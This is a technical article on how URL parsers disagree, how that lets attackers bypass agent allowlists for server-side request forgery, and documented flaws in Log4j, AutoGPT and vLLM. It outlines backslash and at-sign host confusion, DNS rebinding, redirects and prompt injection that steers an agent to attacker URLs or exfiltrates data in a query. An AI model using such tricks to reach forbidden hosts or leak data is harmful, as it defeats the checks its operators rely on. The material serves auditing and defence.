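# When a language model and its tools read the same URL differently: documented exploits and canonicalization as a defence

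## How a URL is read when a language model calls a tool

A URL (uniform resource locator) is the text address of a page, file or service on a network. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out actions for it, and fetching a URL is one of the most common actions. The model writes the URL. Other programs then check it against the agent's permissions, look up the machine and send the request, and each must work out from the same text where the request should go.

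The components that read a URL usually agree on which machine it names. When they don't, a check can approve one machine while the request goes to another, and an attacker who gets the right string in front of the agent can choose that other machine. The problem predates agents. Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl, points in daniel.haxx.se's *Don't mix URL parsers* to a well-known 2017 talk on it by the researcher Orange Tsai, and complained in 2022 that very similar flaws were still turning up. An agent adds another reader before the others, the model itself, and takes URLs from whatever web pages, e-mails and files the model opens.

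### The parts of an address

Here is a URL with every part present:

`https://reader@docs.example.com:8443/reports/2026?page=2#summary`

A URL parser is code that splits such an address into its parts.

| Part | In the example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The protocol to use |
| Userinfo | `reader` | An optional user name for the server |
| Host | `docs.example.com` | The machine to contact |
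| Port | `8443` | The service on that machine |
| Path | `/reports/2026` | The resource wanted |
| Query | `page=2` | Further details, often as name and value |
| Fragment | `summary` | A place inside the resource, once fetched |

*Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005) defines a URL's host by the punctuation around it. A double slash opens the "authority", which holds the userinfo, host and port, and the next slash, question mark or number sign closes it. Within the authority, an at-sign ends the userinfo and a colon introduces the port. The host is what remains, so a parser that misreads one punctuation mark ends up with a different machine or no host at all.

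Only the scheme and the path are required, and the path can be empty. If the port is missing, the client uses the default for the scheme, which is 443 for `https`, so an `https` URL leads to the same place with or without `:443`. Because one destination can be written in many ways, a program that compares URLs first needs canonicalization, which rewrites each URL in a single agreed form. The client removes the fragment before sending the request, so the server never receives it.

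### Two rulebooks

Engineers know Berners-Lee's document as RFC 3986. RFCs ("requests for comments") are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards, and RFC 3986 was the last in a series on URLs that began in 1994. Some parsers still followed older RFCs. In *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022), research teams at the security companies Snyk and Claroty attributed most of the flaws they had found either to systems using several parsers at once or to parsers following different RFCs.

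Browsers follow a different document, WHATWG's *URL Standard*. WHATWG is the group through which Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft maintain browser standards. It calls the document a "living standard", meaning that the editors keep revising it.

RFC 3986 defines a grammar that a string either matches or doesn't, while the WHATWG URL Standard specifies, step by step, a parser that turns a string into a record with a field for each part. Denicola (2026), a contributor to the URL Standard, draws this contrast and adds that using the grammar to split a string into parts is "tricky to do consistently". The WHATWG parser also repairs its input. For example, a space in the path breaks the RFC grammar, but the WHATWG parser encodes the space and continues. It may record a "validation error", which does not stop the parsing.

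Both standards remain in use because different software was built around each. Browsers had to handle years of malformed links, and their makers chose to guess what the writer meant. Developers of command-line tools and server libraries mostly had the RFCs to guide them. According to *Browsers*, a page in curl's documentation, curl follows RFC 3986 with a few concessions to browser behaviour, and still accepts the URLs it accepted in 1998.

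Neither standards body has given way. Blok (2022) quotes the URL Standard's top goal at the time, which was to bring RFC 3986 into line with current software and make it obsolete, and objects that the IETF had never endorsed the newer text. Stenberg, whose own tool mostly follows the RFCs, describes hostility in both camps and expects no merger, and nothing since suggests he was wrong about the merger. On 1 July 2026 van Kesteren (2026), the editor of the URL Standard, proposed an appendix listing its differences from the RFCs. Denicola reviewed the draft the same day, corrected several entries and named seven kinds of difference that were missing. An agent developer shouldn't expect to remember all the differences when even the standard's editor missed some in a first draft.

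Some languages now offer parsers for both RFC 3986 and the URL Standard. The PHP Foundation's *PHP's New URI Extension* (2025) announced that PHP 8.5 would ship a separate parser for each. PHP's older function, `parse_url()`, follows neither standard, and the Foundation gives an example that all three parse differently. The string has no scheme, begins with something that looks like a host name, and has a colon and a number further along. Under RFC 3986 it is a relative path with no host. Under the URL Standard it is an error unless the program supplies a base address to complete it. The old function returns a host and a port, but also leaves the port number in the path. This is an example of parser disagreement, in which two components extract different parts or meanings from the same input. *URL Interop*, Stenberg's running comparison of the two standards with real software on daniel.haxx.se,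 lists known conflicts in the userinfo, host, port, path and fragment. It marks only the scheme as free of conflicts, and its entry for the query has not been written yet.

Three standards treat the example address differently because it contains the user name `reader`. Under the 2005 grammar the address is valid, although Berners-Lee deprecated putting passwords in that position. A WHATWG parser splits it in the same way but records a validation error at the at-sign, because a valid URL string cannot contain a user name. The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110, as quoted in text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2023), advises recipients to treat userinfo in a web address from an untrusted source as an error, because it is most likely there to disguise the real host. Internet Explorer 6 stopped supporting web addresses with userinfo in April 2004.

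### From the model to the network

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report, and the agent has opened a web page that contains the example address.

The model reads the URL as text among other text. Unless it has a parser as a tool, it infers from the look of the string whose site this is and whether fetching it would help with the task. Berners-Lee warned in 2005 that userinfo can imitate a trusted host name, a trick that works by exploiting what people expect a URL to mean and needs no flaw in the software. He had human readers in mind, but the description fits a language model about as well.

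The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that other software run a function. Here it contains the name of a fetching function and the URL as an argument. The harness, the software around the model, reads the tool call, applies the checks and runs the tool. The harness needs the exact URL string. If it trims, decodes or "fixes" the URL for only the check or only the fetch, the two steps receive different strings before any parser has run.

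Next, the validator code decides whether the agent may use the URL. It needs the scheme, host and port because permission usually depends on them. It commonly extracts the host with a URL parser, though a developer in a hurry may just search the string for an approved name.

In many programs, the HTTP client, which is the library that sends the web request, receives the whole URL rather than the parts the validator extracted, so it parses the URL a second time. It uses the host and port to open a connection, then sends the path and query over it. The server also parses what it receives, typically splitting the path into segments and the query into name-value pairs. A misreading at this stage can't change which machine the agent contacted, because the request has already arrived.

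The resolver sits between the client and the network and turns a host name into a network address. It needs only the host, but it has its own rules for what a host may look like. RFC 3986 prescribes no method for looking up names and leaves their syntax to the operating system. It also notes that system routines often accept numeric addresses in more formats than the grammar allows. A validator and a client can therefore agree on every character of the host, while the resolver still reads it as an address that neither of them would have recognised.

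The server may answer with a redirect, which tells the client to fetch a different URL. Many clients follow redirects automatically, so they parse a URL that the model never wrote and look up its host. The validator checks this new URL only if the developer has programmed it to. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) demonstrates what can happen without that second check, using a few lines of code. The validator approves the host in the original URL, the server there redirects the request back to the machine that sent it, and the client receives an internal administration page.

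A person may also see the URL, in an approval request, in a log or under the finished summary, and needs to know which host the agent is about to contact or has contacted. When a URL is displayed to help someone make a trust decision, WHATWG recommends showing its parsed and rewritten form, without the components that invite spoofing. Berners-Lee asks that software at least set the userinfo apart visually. Neither measure deals with lookalike letters or invisible characters, both of which WHATWG lists among the ways to pass off one host as another. Like the model, a person reading an approval prompt does not run the code that will make the connection.

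### What an attacker gains from the wrong destination

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to a destination it should not contact. The attack is useful because the request comes from the server itself, which typically has broader access than an outside client, as MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* explains. According to Include Security, SSRF has two ingredients: outside input flows into a request that the server makes, and the request reaches something the attacker shouldn't be able to read or change. A common target is the metadata service on Amazon's cloud machines, an internal address that can hand out credentials to software on the machine. Amazon added token protection in 2019, but in March 2023 customers still had to switch it on. An agent that runs on a cloud machine or inside a company network and fetches URLs is a server in this sense.

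An outsider can use prompt injection to choose which URL an agent opens. Prompt injection is any text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction, such as a line on a web page telling the reader to open a certain link before continuing. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the agent collects the text during its normal work.

An attacker can also use a URL for exfiltration, which means sending private data to an unauthorised party. URLs suit this because the path and query go to whichever server receives the request, and the attacker can read the data in that server's log without needing a reply. WHATWG warns in general terms that whoever passes a URL on may leak data, and that whoever receives it may act on unexpected input and so should never trust the sender.

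An allowlist is a list of the hosts or addresses that an agent may contact. OWASP (2024), a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, recommends checking the target of every outgoing request against one. A short allowlist works against SSRF because it leaves out internal machines, and against exfiltration because it leaves out the attacker's server. It doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits where an injected instruction can send the agent. A list of forbidden hosts has to account for the many spellings of each address, and Include Security calls writing such a list by hand "a cursed idea". Either kind of list works only if the host that the program checks is the one the request will go to.

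### When a disagreement becomes an exploitable gap

Call the parser that informs the check A, and the parser that informs the action B. For an input u, let A(u) and B(u) be the destinations that the two extract, and let P be the set of destinations that the policy permits. There is an exploitable gap when an attacker can supply some u for which

A(u) ∈ P and B(u) ∉ P.

The check then approves a destination that the request never goes to. A well-documented case comes from Log4j, a logging library for Java. In December 2021 it emerged that an attacker could make a server load code from a remote machine by getting it to log a crafted string. One countermeasure restricted the lookups triggered by such strings to an allowlist, which by default contained only localhost, the name a machine uses for itself. According to Claroty, attackers got round this because Java's `URI` class extracted the host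 for the check, but on some systems, mainly macOS, the code that did the fetching treated the fragment mark differently and took a longer piece of the same string as the host. A(u) was therefore the local machine, which the list permitted, while B(u) was a remote one. The Log4j developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-45046, in version 2.16.0 (2.12.2 for Java 7) by turning the lookups off by default rather than trying to make the two readings agree.

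Every part of the condition is necessary. If A and B extract different hosts but both are on the allowlist, the agent fetches the wrong page and summarizes the wrong report, which is an ordinary bug. If A's reading is forbidden and B's is permitted, the agent refuses an address it could safely have visited, which inconveniences the user and benefits no one.

Without a check, a disagreement between parsers gives an attacker no extra access. If parser A only fills in the host column of a log while B decides where the request goes, a disagreement makes the log wrong, but no permission depends on the log. An agent with no check may still be wide open to SSRF, because the attacker can write the forbidden address plainly. Auditors need to be careful about what counts as a check. If a person approves each request after looking at an address on a screen, that decision is the check, and A is whatever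 produced the text on the screen together with the person's own reading of it.

Misparsed URLs become a security problem when an attacker can look for unusual input and has a way to submit it. If every URL comes from a configuration file that the developer wrote, a misparsed address sends a request to the wrong place once, and the developer corrects it. The PHP Foundation observes that `parse_url()` appears to work on most of the well-formed addresses developers see day to day, which can lead them to regard its security problems as purely theoretical. For those addresses, the problems mostly are theoretical. With an agent, however, an attacker can submit any string they can get the model to write into a tool call, and the range of such strings is hard to bound in advance. The model may copy a strange address exactly or tidy it up, and a developer can't rely on either.

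A and B can be the same piece of code. Include Security groups parser disagreement with two other failures in which a program checks one destination and connects to another: redirects and DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls a domain name has it resolve to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the client connects. The condition covers both failures if A(u) is the destination at the time of the check and B(u) is the destination at the time of connection. Stenberg advises using "one and only one" parser, which removes the disagreement over where the host begins and ends, but a program that follows his advice can still look up the same host twice and get two different answers.

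## Finding where URL parsers disagree

An auditor can't learn from documentation whether a validator and an HTTP client split URLs the same way. Two libraries documented as following RFC 3986 may still differ, mostly on inputs that neither developer thought about. Researchers therefore use differential testing, which *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on a Python data format, defines as applying a single test input to two or more implementations of a protocol or parser. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output in advance. If the outputs differ, either one of the programs is wrong or the standard allows both, and an attacker can use the difference in either case.

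### Parsers and requesters in 2017

Before anyone applied this to servers, Yang, Damopoulos and Portokalidis (2015), in *WYSISNWIV*, tested the major browsers against URL scanners, which look for malicious pages. They found that the same URL could take the scanner to one page and the browser to another. Firefox relied on Google's Safe Browsing blacklist, and its users were exposed to malicious pages whose URLs contained a backslash.

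For *A New Era of SSRF*, Tsai (2017) wrote a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on large numbers of odd inputs to see what goes wrong. Tsai used it to test the built-in libraries of Python, PHP, Perl, Ruby, Java and JavaScript, and the download tools Wget and curl. The work uncovered more than 20 vulnerabilities in those languages and in applications such as WordPress, vBulletin, MyBB and GitHub. Tsai traced them to one root cause, an inconsistency between "URL parsers and URL requesters". In an agent, those are the validator's parser and the HTTP client.

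In one example from Tsai's slides, a string contained three network addresses, and Python's own libraries and the `requests` package between them picked out all three. In another test, Tsai gave curl and eight parsers a malformed URL with an extra at-sign. curl took the earlier of two names as the host, while the parsers in PHP, Perl, Node.js and Go and one of the two Ruby parsers took the later one. The standards also disagree on this case. According to Stenberg's *URL Interop* on daniel.haxx.se, RFC 3986 ends the userinfo at the first at-sign, while the WHATWG standard ends it at the last.

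The applications were the more instructive part, because each contained a real check. WordPress and MyBB both used three components in a row. PHP's `parse_url()` extracted the host, a PHP function looked up its address so that the program could compare it with a list of forbidden ones, and curl, where it was available, sent the request. Tsai found three ways past this arrangement, each at a different joint:

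- The parser and curl extracted different hosts from the same string.
- The lookup function couldn't handle host names with non-ASCII letters, but curl converted such names to ASCII and found the machine. MyBB compared addresses with its list only if the lookup had returned any, so a failed lookup skipped the check.
- curl looked up the name again after the check, which left the program open to DNS rebinding.

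An auditor who compared the outputs of two URL parsers would find only the first of these. To find the second, the auditor has to include the resolver in the test and check what the program does when a component returns nothing. The third doesn't depend on the URL string.

Tsai chained four flaws in GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines, to run arbitrary code on the server. The first was an SSRF flaw in a feature that sends notifications to a URL. The feature had a list of blocked hosts, but the list lacked one unusual spelling of the local machine's address.

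### What the 2022 surveys compared

Snyk and Claroty published the next large comparison in January 2022. They did the research together but give different figures. Claroty lists 16 URL parsing libraries, including curl, Wget and Chrome. Snyk counts 15 libraries and then mentions browsers and fetchers, such as curl and Wget. Claroty's list has 13 entries without curl, Wget and Chrome, so neither of its totals matches Snyk's 15. Claroty sorts the disagreements into five categories and Snyk into four, because Snyk leaves out "scheme mixup".

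Both companies report eight vulnerabilities and list the same eight CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Four are in extensions of Flask, a Python web framework. The others are in Belledonne's internet telephony software, the video player Video.js, the monitoring system Nagios XI, and Clearance, a login library for Ruby. Claroty also writes that one of the eight was a bug in curl's library, but neither list includes a curl entry. Stenberg confirms on daniel.haxx.se that the researchers reported the curl bug and that he fixed it, so the total is best counted as eight numbered vulnerabilities plus one curl bug.

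The categories are more useful to an auditor than the totals. Each describes a kind of odd input and the parts that different software extracts from it. Most of the readings in this table come from Snyk. The last row uses the Log4j bypass that Claroty describes, which seems to fit its definition of scheme mixup.

| Category | What is odd about the URL | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
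| Scheme confusion | It has no scheme | Python's `urllib`: no host, only a path | `urllib3`: the first piece is the host |
| Slash confusion | It has the wrong number of slashes after the scheme | Most Python parsers: no host, and the name is part of the path | curl and JavaScript's `fetch`: the name is the host |
| Backslash confusion | It has backslashes in place of slashes | Most libraries: a backslash is not a slash | Chrome: a backslash is a slash, so a host follows |
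| URL-encoded data confusion | Percent codes replace ordinary letters or digits in the host | Many parsers: the host is the encoded text | Python's `requests` and `urllib`: the host is the decoded name |
| Scheme mixup | A general parser handles a URL that has its own rules | Java's `URI` class: the host ends at the fragment mark | The code that fetched: the host continues past it |

In the first two rows, one parser extracts no host. Snyk demonstrates both cases with short programs that compare the host with a forbidden one. An empty host doesn't match, so the check passes, and the client then repairs the URL and connects. An allowlist would reject the same string because an empty host isn't on it, unless the program treats a missing host as harmless. An attacker facing an allowlist needs a string with two hosts, as in the Log4j bypass and Tsai's address with the extra at-sign. An auditor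 of an agent with an allowlist should look for that pattern first.

Several of the eight vulnerabilities, including those in Nagios XI and Clearance, were open redirects, in which a trusted site sends a visitor's browser to an address the attacker chose. Clearance remembered which page a visitor had asked for and returned them to it after login. The attacker's link went to the trusted site, but its path began with a long run of slashes followed by a host name. Ruby's parser removed two of the slashes, and the visitor's browser, which the Ruby developers didn't control, interpreted the rest as the address of another site. This matters for agents too, because an agent may be permitted to contact the trusted site and then follow its redirect.

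Snyk's two root causes, several parsers in one system and parsers built to different RFCs, explain much of this disagreement. Developers can address the first by using fewer parsers in a program, but nobody can remove the older RFCs from software already in use.

Two academic surveys followed in the same year. In *yoU aRe a Liar*, Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos (2022) collected 1,445 URLs from the parsers' own test suites and ran each suite's URLs through the other parsers, eight in all. After discarding cosmetic differences, such as capital letters in a host name, they counted 4,262 inconsistencies. This total doesn't measure how often parsers disagree on ordinary links, because test suites are full of deliberately awkward URLs and a URL that several parsers split differently is counted more than once. More importantly, 56% of the inconsistencies concerned the scheme, host or port, which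 permission checks usually rely on.

In one of their examples, a backslash came just before an at-sign. Chrome, `urllib3`, `url-parse` and `whatwg-url` extracted one host, while `urllib`, `uri-js`, PHP and curl extracted another. One JavaScript library had already received a fix for this confusion in 2020. Ajmani and colleagues also found that parsers disagreed about control characters, invisible codes such as tabs and line breaks. Some parsers kept them in the host, some encoded them, and others deleted them. PHP replaced them with underscores, and curl rejected the address. Deleting characters is especially troublesome because the extracted host may be a name that never appeared in the input.

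Their attacks were proofs of concept, and they also found that the Chrome browser corrected some URLs that its parsing library had misread. An auditor should therefore test both the function that makes the request, in the version the agent runs, and the parsing library underneath it. Identifying that library takes some care. Ajmani and colleagues write that Python's `requests` depends on `urllib`, while Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, list it as depending on `urllib3`, and those two parsers read the backslash example differently.

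Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022) independently reached much the same result in *Equivocal URLs*. Each widely used parser they studied deviated from the standards somewhere, and in some cases clients would contact different hosts for the same URL. They sorted thousands of differences into seven pitfalls. They also used the ambiguity to get misleading URLs past Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, so scanners still had the weakness that Yang and colleagues had reported seven years earlier.

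### Why comparing outputs finds more

Test suites contain the oddities that somebody has already thought of. Kallus and Smith wanted to find new ones, and wrote a fuzzer that searches for them automatically. It starts with 200 URLs from the test suite of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, and gives each one to every parser. While a parser runs, the fuzzer records which steps from one piece of the program to the next it takes. For an input I and parsers 1 to n, the record is

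F(I) = (E₁(I), E₂(I), …, Eₙ(I)),

where Eᵢ(I) is the set of steps that parser i took. If the fuzzer has seen the same F(I) before, it drops the input, because the parsers did nothing new. If F(I) is new and the parsers disagree, it reports the input. If F(I) is new and they agree, it changes the input slightly and tries again in the next round. A change may replace, delete or insert a random byte, or swap a whole part of the URL for another that the grammar allows in that place.

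Kallus and Smith's main novelty is how they define disagreement. Earlier fuzzers of this kind compared only exit codes, the numbers programs return to signal success or failure, which finds inputs that one parser accepts and another rejects. Kallus and Smith also compared the parts that the parsers extracted, so they could find inputs that all the parsers accept but split differently.

To exploit a parser disagreement in an agent, an attacker needs the validator and the client to accept the same URL but extract different hosts. Both exit codes then signal success, so comparing exit codes doesn't reveal the disagreement. If the validator rejects the URL, a properly written harness sends no request, and if the client rejects it, no request leaves the machine.

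In the backslash case, for example, all six Python parsers in the study accepted the address but disagreed about the host. `yarl`, Hyperlink, `furl` and Python's own `urllib` took the name after the at-sign, while `rfc3986` and `urllib3` took the name before it. A fuzzer that compared only exit codes would have missed this disagreement. Ajmani and colleagues had found the same split between `urllib` and `urllib3` by a different method.

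Every one of the six parsers had bugs. These are the main ones besides the backslash:

| Part | What went wrong | Parsers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Accepted a scheme that begins with a full stop | `urllib`, `yarl`, Hyperlink |
| Scheme | Did not accept a full stop inside a scheme, and took the text before the colon as the host | `urllib3` |
| Host | Accepted a character that both standards forbid | All six |
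| Port | Accepted spaces, a plus sign and an underscore in the number | `urllib`, Hyperlink, `rfc3986` |
| Port | Accepted digits from other scripts | `urllib`, Hyperlink, `rfc3986`, `furl` |
| Port | Rejected valid numbers with several leading zeros | `urllib3` |

The parsers that accepted strange port numbers converted the port with Python's `int()` function, which accepts far more than plain digits. It also removes line breaks from either end of the text, so a port that began or ended with one was still accepted. HTTP uses line breaks to separate headers, which is why Kallus and Smith warn that harmless-looking parsing bugs can become vulnerabilities when a program inserts the URL into another protocol.

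These bugs add a third cause to Snyk's two, which is that parsers ignore rules the standards agree on. All six parsers ignored the standards' rule about the forbidden character in the host.

The method is noisy. When Kallus and Smith added the parsers from curl's library, Wget and a C++ library, differences in how much each one tolerates produced so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They also couldn't reliably tell when two reports came from the same bug. An auditor has an easier job because they only have to compare two programs, the validator and the client, starting with the host, port and scheme.

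### The case against mixing parsers

Stenberg argues that conclusions drawn from one parser's output may not hold when a different parser reads the same string. Developers can easily mix parsers without noticing, because the second may be inside a library they installed for another purpose.

Stenberg's remedy is to remove one of the parsers. In 2018, largely in reaction to Tsai's talk, the curl project gave programs access to curl's own parser, so that a program that fetches a URL with curl can also check it with the same parser. Where a system mixes languages and can't share a parser, Stenberg suggests extracting the URL's parts once and passing those on instead of the full URL. Tsai similarly advised using only the IP address and host name after the check, not the input URL. Snyk recommends parsing once, at the point where a request enters the system.

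The argument for using a single parser is sound, and the surveys support it, because an attacker then has no second reading of the URL to exploit. But it assumes that the developer can choose the parser. In the Clearance case, the second parser was in the visitor's browser. In an agent, a language model also interprets the URL, and no library call can replace its interpretation.

Stenberg expected another report with more URL problems "a few years down the line", but two appeared within the year, one by Ajmani and colleagues and the other by Reynolds and colleagues.

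### Whether one standard would end the problem

In March 2023, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh opened a thread in WHATWG's issue tracker to collect every case in which a parsing difference had led to a security flaw. Leitschuh (2023) began with an SSRF flaw at the US Department of State, a Google JavaScript library that selected the wrong authority, and an open redirect labelled as Apache's. Van Kesteren, the URL standard's editor, replied that security was "a large part of the reason" for the whole effort.

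The Apache case supports the view that conflicting standards cause real damage. According to SonarSource, a code security company, the flaw was in `mod_auth_openidc`, a login module for the Apache server. The module checked where it was about to send the visitor. Browsers treat a backslash as a slash, but the module's parser did not, so the module approved one host and the browser went to another. Adopting a WHATWG parser would have required large changes, so the maintainers added a special case that converts backslashes to slashes before the check. This fixes the flaw but does not address any other difference between the two standards.

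Van Kesteren proposes that all software move to the WHATWG standard. Browsers can't go back to RFC 3986, as van Kesteren argued in 2018, because existing web pages depend on the newer behaviour. Following one standard would have prevented the `mod_auth_openidc` flaw and most of the slash and backslash confusion, but there are several reasons to think it wouldn't be enough.

Parsers that follow the same standard still disagree. WebKit (2016) reported that no shipping browser passed more than about two thirds of the conformance tests for the URL Standard. Browsers may well have improved since then, but Ajmani and colleagues found a similar problem among libraries in 2022. They classed Chrome, `whatwg-url` and `url-parse` as WHATWG parsers. On the 497 URLs from the tests of `whatwg-url`, Chrome's library differed from `whatwg-url` 440 times and `url-parse` did so 290 times. These counts overstate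 the gap because they include errors and, for Chrome, leave out the browser's later corrections, but accounting for this would hardly eliminate it. The PHP Foundation reports that volunteers testing the two libraries behind PHP's new parsers, one for each standard, found existing bugs in both.

The URL Standard also describes URLs in two ways, through rules for writing valid URLs and through a parser that handles any string. In June 2026 van Kesteren passed on the results of a fuzzing run by Denicola and the language model Claude, which compared the rules with the parser on about 1.1 million inputs. Three kinds of mismatch remained. In one, the writing rules accepted a host that ends in a number as a domain name, while the parser tried to read it as a network address. The parser rejected most such hosts with an error, which is safe, but it accepted some with only a warning. A validator built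 from the writing rules of that time and a client built from the parser would have read those hosts differently, even though both followed the same standard. WHATWG has since closed this gap by changing the writing rules so that a host ending in a number is not a valid domain.

A standard also doesn't determine where a program puts its check. In January 2026, RelunSec (2026) argued in WHATWG's tracker that developers assume a conforming parser is safe for validation, although its repairs can turn a harmless-looking string into an address for the local machine, and asked for an optional strict mode. Earlier in the discussion, Snell (2026), who maintains the JavaScript platform Node.js, had written that Node does what the standard defines and that he saw no vulnerability. Van Kesteren asked why an address that the filter had rejected should reach the parser, and later added that he would never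 filter unparsed input and would use the same parser throughout the system.

Van Kesteren is right about the design, because a check on the raw string doesn't test what the client will use, however good the parser is. RelunSec is also right that developers make this mistake, and a strict mode would at least turn some silent repairs into errors. But both concede that conforming to a standard doesn't protect a program that checks the URL before parsing it.

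A single standard is unlikely in any case. Masinter (2021), who co-wrote RFC 3986, called clear documentation of all the differences an important step towards making that RFC obsolete. The draft appendix of July 2026 was an attempt to list them, but WHATWG had not added it to the URL Standard by that autumn. Auditors can already use each difference listed in the draft and in Stenberg's comparison as the basis for a test.

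### What developers have fixed

Most of the individual flaws in the surveys are gone from current versions.

| Finding | Reported by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PHP's `parse_url()` and curl extract different hosts around a fragment mark | Tsai | PHP 7.0.13 has the fix |
| curl and several parsers extract different hosts around an extra at-sign | Tsai | curl 7.54.0 has the fix |
| The same with a space added | Tsai | curl's developers declined to change it in 2017 |
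| Four chained flaws in GitHub Enterprise | Tsai | Version 2.8.7 is no longer vulnerable |
| Percent codes in host names in curl | Claroty and Snyk | Stenberg had fixed it by January 2022 |
| Open redirect in Nagios XI | Claroty and Snyk | Version 5.8.5 has the fix |
| The other seven numbered flaws | Claroty and Snyk | Patches exist, except for unsupported Flask versions |
| Bugs in Python parsers | Kallus and Smith | By May 2023, two patches in Python's own library and one each in `rfc3986` and `urllib3`, with many reports still under review |

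curl's developers gave a reason for declining the variant with a space: curl doesn't check that a URL is fully correct and relies on the program to supply correct input. Van Kesteren calls this a "garbage-in" policy and a huge security issue, while admitting that attackers don't seem to have exploited it much. Whatever one thinks of the policy, it leaves the checking to whoever writes the harness.

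Canva's *When URL parsers disagree (CVE-2023-38633)* describes a newer case in librsvg, a library that draws vector images. Librsvg contained two URL parsers, one written in Rust and one from the GLib library, which interpreted addresses of local files differently. An attacker could use this difference to reach files outside the permitted folder. A developer who counted librsvg as a single component would have missed the disagreement. Encoding also remains inconsistent, and *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026) warns that some clients keep older behaviour for compatibility.

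Recent testing has mostly moved to other targets. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) applied Kallus and Smith's measure of new program behaviour to software that parses HTTP requests. *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (2025) had language models write about 400 awkward URLs from the rules in RFC 3986. Each began as a valid URL and broke one rule in one part, so the cause of a difference was easy to see. The researchers compared five web servers and found two new bugs, one with null bytes (a character code of zero) and one with very long URLs. *CornerCase* (2026), which also used model-written tests, reports null-byte problems in the servers h2o and Caddy; h2o's developers have fixed theirs. These bugs affect a server after the request has reached it, so they can't send an agent to the wrong machine. The method would work just as well for testing validators and clients.

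In its May 2026 review of the field, *PickleFuzzer* still cited the 2022 and 2023 surveys for disagreements about the host. The surveys' tables describe library versions that are now several years old. An auditor can reuse the categories and test inputs, but has to rerun the inputs on the versions the agent uses.

The hardest problem to fix has been old parsers that much other software depends on. PHP 8.5 offers two parsers that follow standards but keeps the older `parse_url()`, and PHP's manual now warns that checking a URL with one parser may be useless if the code that fetches it uses another. WordPress, one of Tsai's examples in 2017, still relied on `parse_url()` when the contributor zodiac1978 (2026) proposed on its issue tracker to replace it with one of the new parsers. A trial with the WHATWG parser failed 79 of 122 tests, partly because that parser returns nothing for a relative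 URL unless the program also supplies a base URL. A later patch handled relative URLs, but more than 5,000 plugins call the old function and some may depend on its quirks.

The developers in zodiac1978's discussion preferred the WHATWG parser because WordPress mostly exchanges URLs with browsers. That is a good reason for links on a page, but the proposal was meant to prevent SSRF. In Tsai's account, WordPress sent its own requests through curl, which mostly follows RFC 3986, so a check that parses URLs as browsers do can still disagree with curl.

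## Checking an address with the parser that will fetch it

In the backslash case from Kallus and Smith's study, the Python libraries `urllib` and `yarl` take the name after the at-sign as the host, while `urllib3` takes the name before it. Three flaws in AI software, all published between March 2025 and March 2026, came from programs that checked a URL with a library that reads it one way and fetched it with a library that reads it the other way. One was in AutoGPT, a platform for building agents. The other two were in vLLM, a program that runs language models as a service, and the fix for the first vLLM flaw introduced the second.

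### AutoGPT: one library checks, another fetches

AutoGPT's users build agents from "blocks", each of which performs one kind of action, such as sending a web request. Before sending a request, AutoGPT checked the URL to prevent SSRF. The check extracted the host with `urlparse`, from Python's built-in `urllib`, but AutoGPT then sent the request with `requests`, which parses URLs with `urllib3`.

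OSV's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the flaw to "hostname confusion" between the two libraries. Its example URL has a name for the local machine before the backslash and a well-known public site after the at-sign. OSV doesn't specify which library extracted which host, but the bypass works only if `urlparse` extracted the public site and `requests` extracted the local machine. This matches the split between Kallus and Smith's two camps.

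OSV and Tenable both rate the flaw 7.5, or "high", on CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, but they disagree about the harm it could do. OSV's rating is for a flaw that lets an attacker alter data but not read it, while the rating in Tenable's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025) is for one that lets an attacker read data but not alter it. Tenable's version is more plausible, since the obvious use of a block that fetches pages is to read something.

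OSV gives 0.4.0 as the fixed version for CVE-2025-0454 and lists releases 0.1.0 to 0.3.1 as affected, but those releases belong to the original AutoGPT program, which used the same version numbers earlier. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025) correctly lists the AutoGPT platform as affected from beta 0.2.1 onwards and fixed in beta 0.4.0. A scanner that relied on OSV's list could flag the old program and miss the platform.

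*fix(backend): Add stricter URL validation for block requests (#8890)* (Majdy, 2024) describes a December 2024 change to AutoGPT's check. The new code turned every backslash into a forward slash before parsing and added a scheme if the URL had none. It accepted only `http` and `https`, required the host to match a pattern for ordinary domain names, looked up the host's addresses and rejected private ones. Replacing the backslashes makes `urlparse` and `requests` end the host at the same place, which closes the gap that OSV describes. Majdy's change may not be the official fix, because NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, links to a commit with a different identifier as the patch.

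The rewriting step also had a bug. If someone entered only `http://`, the code stripped the trailing slashes, no longer recognised the rest as a scheme, and added a second `http://` in front. The resulting URL had a host called "http". *fix(backend): Fix validation of hostname-less URLs (#9171)* explains that this URL passed the check for a missing host and failed only when the lookup timed out. The bug only wasted time, but it shows that a validator that edits its input can produce a host the user never entered.

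### Why a model server fetches images for strangers

Some of the models that vLLM runs accept images, audio and video as well as text. A user can include the file in the request as encoded text, or give a URL for the server to download. The second option is convenient for users with large files, but it lets anyone who can send a request to the model choose what the server fetches.

vLLM originally fetched from any host. After a report of SSRF (CVE-2025-6242), the developers added an option that lets the server's operator list the permitted hosts. They put the check in vLLM itself because a network filter outside it would be hard to write, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*. Companies often run vLLM under llm-d, which manages many copies of it in containers, and llm-d can't easily distinguish requests that vLLM makes for its own purposes from those that a user has provoked.

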